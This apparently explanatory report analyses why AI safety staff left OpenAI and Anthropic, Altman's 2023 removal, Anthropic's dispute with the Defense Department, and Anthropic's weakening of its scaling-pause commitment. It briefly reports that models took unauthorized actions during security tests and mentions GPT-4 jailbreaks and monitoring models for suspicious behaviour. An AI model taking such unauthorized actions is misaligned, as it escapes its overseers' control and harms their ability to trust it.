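Hirschman also gave a reason to stay that applies well to AI safety. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive it, but someone who leaves an organization that endangers the public still lives with the danger. A researcher who expects a lab to build a dangerous model may therefore stay to influence the lab, even when unhappy there. But this reason grows stronger with the danger, so it can justify staying however badly things go.

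### The price of criticizing OpenAI

A researcher who resigns and then explains why on X uses both exit and voice. OpenAI's exit agreements made this expensive. According to Kahn, departing employees had to promise in writing not to criticize the company or acknowledge that the promise existed. If they broke it, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI had told employees they would also lose this equity if they refused to sign.

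Saunders wrote that the agreements threatened people with the loss of millions of dollars, and that OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate. He had planned to leave fairly quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who stayed. He wrote that the agreement "broke my trust completely", and he became a public critic.

The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said the company was correcting its paperwork and that former employees could ask him to fix the agreements they had signed. Saunders says the company changed course only after considerable pressure from inside and outside.

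A threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will take it back over a critical post. The expected cost of the post is then $200,000. The agreements could also discourage current OpenAI employees who knew about them from speaking out. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their equity. Saunders pointed out that the company could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then used the agreement to stop that person from warning the government or the public.

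Altman's explanation fits the organizational lens, since lawyers can put a harsh clause into a standard form that the chief executive never reads. The company's refusal to negotiate is harder to explain this way, because it means someone there knew the terms and defended them.

The agreements also mean that a lack of criticism from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no complaints. Later farewell statements are more informative, although people may still hold back out of friendship or because they hope to work with the company again. Legal protection for staff who report problems would further reduce the risk of speaking up.

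### Closing a team without dismissing anyone

OpenAI closed two more teams with related work over the next two years, and in 2026 it merged the leadership of safety and research.

| Unit | Its work | What OpenAI did | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than humans | Closed it in May 2024 | Other jobs in the company |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed it in October 2024 | Economists to the new chief economist, the rest to other teams |
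| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Closed it in early 2026 | All seven members to other teams |
| Separate head of safety | Leading the safety teams | Merged the role with research in July 2026 | The head of safety left |

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, resigned from OpenAI after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he was leaving because he wanted more freedom to publish, wanted to be independent of the industry, and had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He still recommended the company as a place to work, including on safety.

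Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish, but OpenAI's limits had become too much for him. Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. They may have been describing the same review process. The organizational lens explains why that process became stricter. As OpenAI became better known, any paper could cause the company trouble, so more departments had a reason to check each one.

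Rosie Campbell, a member of Brundage's team, also left. In May 2026 she testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which the company won (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that members of the team could look for other jobs in the company, but that she found none that let her do the work she wanted. When OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the huge amounts of computing power that AI development requires, she agreed that commercial products needed it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

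Her case shows how a company can lose safety work without firing anyone. The staff keep their salaries, but the team no longer has a manager to request chips for it or a shared list of problems to work on. Those who care most about the old work then have the strongest reason to leave.

Brundage arranged for some of the team's projects to go to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was setting up. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also closed this team, less than a year and a half after announcing it, and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Because the team existed to promote OpenAI's mission, its closure, unlike the end of Superalignment, did not remove a group of safety researchers, but any projects it had inherited had to move again.

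In July 2026, the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as OpenAI combined safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The change could help safety staff see new models earlier and share in a larger computing budget, since they may work alongside the people who train the models. But one executive now has to choose between the two kinds of work. Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune (2024). A dispute like that at least reaches someone above both sides, whereas an executive in charge of both safety and research can settle a dispute between them before anyone else hears of it.

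These closures count against the naive forecast that a safety team keeps its share of the company's staff. They only partly fit the organizational lens, which predicts small adjustments rather than the closure of whole teams. Two of the teams closed as their leaders left, which favors the personal lens. But a fast-growing company may reorganize its product teams just as often. Without a list of all the teams OpenAI closed, outsiders can't tell whether it treated safety teams differently.

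### Leaving for Anthropic, and leaving Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders had all been leaders at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). They left after a dispute with its executives and started Anthropic in 2021, saying that they wanted to put safety first. A lack of resources does not explain their departure well. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had co-led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had successfully pushed to use ten thousand GPUs for GPT-3. Several of the other founders had worked closely with him on these models. The departure of so many close colleagues for the same new company fits the personal lens, although they may also have shared a technical view of the risks.

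Their exit meant that a safety researcher unhappy at OpenAI could move to a competitor that did similar work, as Leike did in 2024. On Hirschman's theory, this could have made OpenAI's managers more attentive to complaints, because researchers could credibly threaten to leave. It could also have led the people most likely to complain to leave the company.

Anthropic later had public resignations of its own. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and at Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September. Because Coxon worked on training, this was not a case of a safety team losing resources. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*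 (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon's judgment that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much smarter than humans. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

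Disagreement about the size of the risk doesn't explain why Coxon left, because Hubinger's estimate was also alarming and he stayed. They may have differed on the strategic question of whether a careful company does more good by continuing to compete. Pay is not an obvious reason either, since Anthropic was preparing to list its shares within weeks, although Coxon may have kept any vested equity.

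*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public interest in AI risk surged after the resignation and grew further when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Employees had already had some effect by speaking up. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly because of such concerns, while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. But on August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

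## What leaders and boards decide in person

Most of the people who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in protest objected to choices that a handful of executives had made. Those executives' power doesn't show that they mattered as individuals, because other people in the same jobs might have made the same choices. In *Personality and Politics* (1969), the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated the question of whether events would have gone differently without a person's action from the question of whether someone else in the same position would have acted differently. Suppose a chief executive approves the release of a model that passed all its tests. The lab couldn't have released it without that approval, but almost any chief executive would have given it, so the executive's character explains very little about the decision.

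### When one person can change the outcome

Individuals matter most when they hold formal power, such as a vote, a veto or the right to sign. A researcher with strong views and no vote has to persuade someone who has one. Individuals also matter more when no routine covers the situation. Labs release models several times a year and have procedures for it, but they rarely dismiss a chief executive or refuse a government's demand, so the people in charge have to improvise when those situations arise.

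Cautious and bold people will often draw the same conclusion from a clear test result. But when the evidence is missing or conflicting, they rely on what they already believe about the risk, their rivals or one another.

An analyst can use these conditions to decide where to apply the personal lens, but not to test whether its explanation is right. That requires asking what someone else who could realistically have got the job would have done with the same information and under the same pressure. Nobody can run this experiment, but the analyst can compare the decision-maker with predecessors and successors, as Linstone did with the three heads of the Bonneville Power Administration, or with people who faced a similar choice elsewhere. These comparisons are imperfect because the circumstances usually change along with the person.

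### Musk v. OpenAI as a source

The removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 met all three conditions. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of betraying its nonprofit mission. He asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and, according to Ruwitch (2026), for the court to remove both men from their posts.

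The three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on May 18, 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had aided the alleged breach (Fortune, 2026).

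The jurors therefore never weighed the merits of the case (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). Neither OpenAI's victory nor the testimony against Altman establishes whether he was honest with his board. The witnesses spoke under oath, but several had interests of their own. Former directors were defending their decision to fire him. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, now run competing companies, although Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified.

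### What the directors said Altman had kept from them

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17, 2023, it announced that he was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and the directors described most of the episodes behind this complaint only later.

Two episodes concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint review board whose procedures OpenAI and Microsoft set up in 2021. Microsoft says it reviews the most capable models before their first release or a later deployment. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner,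 one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

The India test was one of the red flags that led to the firing, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft ran the test without approval, and the directors complained that Altman didn't report it. These are separate failures, and the organizational lens may explain the first. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India, based on earlier models, since late 2020. If engineers added GPT-4 to a trial already running, they may not have thought of it as a new deployment that needed a review. That would not explain why the directors heard nothing from Altman, unless he didn't know either.

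Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told OpenAI's board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned about it on Twitter. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, based on a type of model that was already available, and few people expected it to become so popular. Management could have honestly considered the launch too minor for the board, but without notice the directors couldn't oversee it.

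The directors don't seem to have known much about GPT-4 either. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan describes testing the model for OpenAI before its release and then finding that the board had not tried it and was unaware of its jailbreaks. This could reflect poorly on Altman, on the directors (who could have asked for access), or on both.

The most direct evidence is Murati's testimony about a later model, which Sutskever's memo to the directors identifies as GPT-4 Turbo. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the joint board. Sutskever's memo included the same episode, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed a review.

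These episodes concerned whether the people responsible for oversight were getting accurate information, and none involved a test result showing that a model was dangerous. Murati described her concerns as "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Sutskever saw a closer connection with safety, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

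### Altman's side

After the crisis, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had believed removing him would reduce the company's management problems, but it concluded that his conduct did not require removal. Altman said at the time that he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

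These findings partly support Altman. They count against the popular story that the directors had discovered something frightening in the lab. But they also match the reason the directors had given, which was a loss of trust. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm dealt with the India test or the joint board's approvals.

In May 2026, Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). This testimony counters Musk's claim to be the defender of the original mission, but it has little bearing on what Altman told his directors in 2022 and 2023.

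### Four votes out of six

The board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, and Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Removing Altman took four votes. He and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so any one of the other four could have blocked it by voting no.

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in 2023. The three outside directors then asked him to write a memo, and he sent them 52 pages as a disappearing email. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Marketing AI Institute quotes Sutskever as saying he didn't tell Altman about the directors' discussions because he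 feared Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people he named in the memo, and later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors also had other grounds. McCauley testified that Altman's behavior had caused repeated crises and that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust him, according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner testified that the complaints from Murati and Sutskever had significantly advanced concerns the board already had.

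Toner's seat was also in dispute. In October 2023 she published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman discussed her removal with Sutskever, who at one point supported it. Altman also reportedly misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to go. The directors could see this as another example of the conduct they objected to, but it also gave them a personal reason to act before Altman did.

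The replacement test gives fairly strong support to the personal lens here. Sutskever judged that a board with different members would not have removed Altman, which is why he waited. The directors who took over after the crisis reviewed the same history and kept Altman, though this comparison is weaker evidence because by then everyone knew how the staff would react. Still, the dismissal in November 2023 happened because four particular directors had stopped trusting Altman, and no test result, budget cycle or written procedure called for it.

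### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed the document that removed Altman, and they announced the decision the next day. They made Murati interim chief executive and took Brockman off the board. Brockman then quit the company.

On Saturday, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that this could be consistent with the company's mission. The directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, remembered the other directors as more supportive, especially Toner. Toner disputes this and says she didn't arrange the call. The talks soon ended.

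Negotiations over Altman's return continued through Sunday. That night he texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." The directors were about to replace her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

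More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Nadella's offer unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Murati's name came first. On Monday morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that Sutskever had signed too. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

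### Why the removal failed

Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, and even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him. They still had the legal right to run OpenAI with Shear in charge. But about 97 percent of the employees had threatened to leave, and the company could barely have operated without them.

Threats to resign are often empty because people would lose their pay, their colleagues and their projects. Nadella's offer changed that, since OpenAI's employees could move together, keep working under Altman and use Microsoft's computers. In Hirschman's terms, an easy exit gave them a much stronger voice. They also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The signatures don't show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many signed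 to protect their shares or keep their team together.

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had invested $10 billion that year and supplied OpenAI's computing power. Strategic calculation explains its position well. If Altman returned, Microsoft's investment was safe, and if he didn't, it could hire most of the people who had made the investment valuable. Almost any chief executive of Microsoft would have had reason to make them a similar offer, though some would have taken longer than three days.

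The organizational lens therefore explains the failure better than the personal one. The board's authority came from a nonprofit charter, but the company depended on staff and capital that the board didn't control. McCauley had believed OpenAI's structure would let it "resist pressure from investors". It couldn't in this case, because the investor and the employees wanted the same thing.

Murati's conduct is the best evidence for the personal lens at this stage. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to tell her team her complaints had helped cause the firing. Toner thought Murati was waiting to find out which side would win and didn't realize that her support could decide the outcome. If Murati had publicly supported the firing, fewer people might have signed the letter. Murati said she backed Altman's return because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling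 apart", according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Many people in her position would have felt the same pressure.

The directors also made their task harder. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. More experienced directors might have published their evidence, found an interim chief executive who would defend the decision, and spoken to Microsoft beforehand. That could have reduced the opposition, but the company would still have depended on the people who opposed the board.

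### Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was running on the department's classified networks. The company's terms excluded using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use".

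Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave the company until the evening of February 27 to agree. The department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. That designation is normally meant for companies connected to foreign adversaries. The department also threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

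On February 26, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law did not yet address this. He offered to work with the department on making such weapons more reliable, and to help it switch to another supplier if it preferred.

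President Trump responded the next day by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and giving the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. A later presidential memorandum told national security agencies to make sure no supplier could disable or restrict an AI system they relied on. It also directed them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against this policy, but allowed waivers of up to a year. Around the same time, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with help from Anthropic's engineers.

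OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department on the night of February 27. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and the contract cited existing laws and the department's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of its technical safeguards. After criticism, Altman conceded the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

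The two companies named similar limits but protected them differently. Anthropic wanted restrictions that would hold even if the law allowed the use. OpenAI relied more on rules that the government could change, and the later memorandum called for the autonomous-weapons directive to be revised and then updated every year.

### Conviction, identity or calculation?

The refusal could have been a business calculation. Anthropic's annualized revenue in February was about $14 billion, so the whole contract was worth at most 1.4 percent of that. Refusing could also help the company recruit and keep researchers who cared about safety. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

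But nobody at Anthropic could have counted on that, and losing the contract was the smaller risk. Before the deadline, Hegseth had threatened the supply-chain designation, which put at risk sales to every company that also worked for the military. Anthropic's executives later told a court that it could cost billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A company concerned mainly with revenue would probably have looked for a compromise like OpenAI's. Calculation explains the refusal only if Anthropic valued its staff's trust and its reputation very highly, and it still doesn't explain why these depended so much on the two limits.

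Amodei's convictions are a plausible answer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, he warned that democratic governments could also misuse AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wrote this before the refusal, so it is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, although the dispute with the department had already started.

However, the replacement test supports company identity as the explanation. Amodei's most realistic replacement was another of the safety-minded founders who had left OpenAI with him, and most of them would probably have refused too. An outsider hired to increase government sales might have signed, but Anthropic was unlikely to appoint one. Comparing Amodei with Altman doesn't isolate the effect of their beliefs, because their companies also differed.

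The organizational lens also explains what Anthropic defended. The two limits were already in its terms, and the department had been using Claude under them. Anthropic was keeping to its existing practice when it refused the department's demand for a change. The company's identity therefore seems the best explanation for the refusal itself, with Amodei's convictions as one source of that identity. He may have had more personal influence on how the company refused. It issued a signed public statement a day before the deadline instead of quietly seeking wording both sides could accept.

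Identity is a less reliable guide when a limit applies to Anthropic's own AI development rather than to a customer's use of AI. The company gave up its commitment to pause in the same week that it refused to change its terms for the military.

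## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

On February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The Defense Department's demands probably didn't cause the change, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. He published a long account of his reasons, and Anthropic's older policies are still public, so outsiders can follow this reversal more closely than most decisions at frontier labs.

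### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level of capability. Scaling meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

Staff had to test a model for dangerous capabilities every time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grew fourfold. They aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would therefore be tested again before it reached that level.

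If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, staff had to stop training and investigate. If the warning was a false alarm, they could write better tests, update the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff had to lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

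A long pause would be expensive, so Anthropic promised to plan its finances around the possibility. Its partners would keep the models they already had.

Only an "extreme emergency" could justify much looser rules. Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which AI could help defend against. The company would have to consult governments first. Ordinary competition didn't count as an emergency. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

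### How the escape clause widened

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had a much broader exception. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

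The clause no longer required a rogue state; a careless competitor was enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic didn't list it among the notable changes in its change log.

The main text still read like a firm promise. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would use interim measures that were just as protective, and if it had none, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training any comparable or stronger model until its security met the standard. The company introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this description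 in May of that year, three months after Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite.

METR, which developed the concept of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky, had already suggested an escape clause in September 2023. It added that a lab using the clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

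Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It moved many of its most demanding requirements to the second list.

| Version | If adequate safeguards aren't ready | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses training or delays the release | No exception except in an extreme emergency |
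| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic uses equivalent interim measures, withdraws the model or pauses training | Anthropic may lower its own requirements |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic describes the risk and explains its decision in a Risk Report | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead |

Apart from the pause itself, the most important requirement that Anthropic reduced to a recommendation was protecting model weights from theft by states. This level of protection corresponds roughly to Security Level 4 on a scale developed by the research organization RAND. Anthropic also dropped its promise to write a safety case for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explaining why.

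Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises at least ASL-3 protection against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

One addition was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which the company grades its own progress. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

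Another was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report covers all public models and some that only staff can use, and Anthropic must use it to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

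Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Karnofsky thinks reviews should ideally start earlier, but says suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them, which would give those organizations a conflict of interest.

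### Four revisions by July 2026

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic still promises to delay development of "highly capable" models in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then match their precautions before continuing. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation it says it expects.

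Karnofsky admits that Anthropic would find it very hard to know how capable and safe its competitors' models are. He thinks these promises have little effect either way and sees them mainly as a statement of intentions.

The smaller revisions both tightened and loosened the policy. In early April, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in other situations too. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete Risk Report, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive it.

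Anthropic also changed the definition of "highly capable" in July. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth a year (9 × 9).

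Under the July wording, a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't meet the second condition, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. But the same threshold determines when the company has to consider a mandatory outside review and when its two promises to delay apply, so a narrower definition makes both the review requirement and the promises less likely to take effect.

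### Ambiguous thresholds and state-proof security

Part of Anthropic's official explanation is technical. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the test results would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the results didn't show clearly whether its models had crossed one, and a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous can't easily convince others that it is.

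The higher thresholds would also have required safeguards that Anthropic didn't expect to have in time. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. The policy left the safeguards largely undefined, but people generally understood them to include protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to provide that protection so quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

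Anthropic supports this with RAND's judgment that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations mostly call for Level 4, so the quotation doesn't show that the standard it now recommends was unachievable. The case against Level 4 depends more on Karnofsky's judgment about the time available.

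Most of the evidence was old, which makes the decision hard to explain through the technical lens. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and spent nine months trying and failing to determine how dangerous its models were. He had thought since 2023 that security against state attackers would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. He sees the rewrite mainly as correcting design flaws, and writes that neither a rise in current risk nor a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted it.

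The technical argument also has a gap. If Anthropic can't build the safeguards in time, it could keep the old policy and pause. To conclude that it should drop its commitment to pause instead, the company needs a further argument about what its competitors would do.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is a strategic calculation that depends on distinguishing between the total risk from AI and the part that one lab adds.

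Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs have equally dangerous models and that thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If one lab deletes its model and stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. That lab has given up its business to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points. If all five did the same, the risk would be zero.

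But if each of the five labs makes the same calculation, none of them stops. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives labs a reason to weaken their commitments further. For a similar reason, Anthropic had in 2023 rejected excuses based on rivals' models.

Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the pause might even help them raise money and recruit. He therefore doesn't think the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks that a warning would persuade few people while the evidence is ambiguous, and that a lab calling for a joint slowdown is more credible when it is winning. He still thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define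 them in advance.

If Karnofsky is right about the rivals, a binding promise from Anthropic would not make them stop. But he doesn't name the companies, and outsiders can't check how they would respond. Anthropic's policy describes the situation as a "collective action problem", which suggests more hope of cooperation than his account does.

Strategic calculation explains why Anthropic didn't want to pause alone, but not why it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic itself said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. If it had, the existing escape clause would probably have allowed the company to continue.

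Karnofsky didn't want to wait because he thought staff needed a single plan, and the achievable goals in the Roadmap would have competed with the old requirements. He also thought that if Anthropic used the clause at the last minute, other labs might learn that they could drop a safety commitment without causing alarm as soon as it became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't.

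### Pressure on the people who assessed the risk

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also describes how the old rules affected staff who had to judge whether a model was dangerous. If they couldn't tell from testing whether a new model would substantially help a state with moderate resources develop biological weapons (roughly the next threshold in that area), the 2025 policy's rule for unclear results would have required safeguards that Anthropic didn't have and couldn't build quickly. Anthropic would therefore have had to pause or slow down.

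The staff would know this while they chose tests, interpreted the scores and wrote their conclusions. They might also believe, as Karnofsky did, that a pause would do the public little good. Every ambiguous result would then give them a reason to prefer the reading that let the company continue, even if no manager asked them to. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track.

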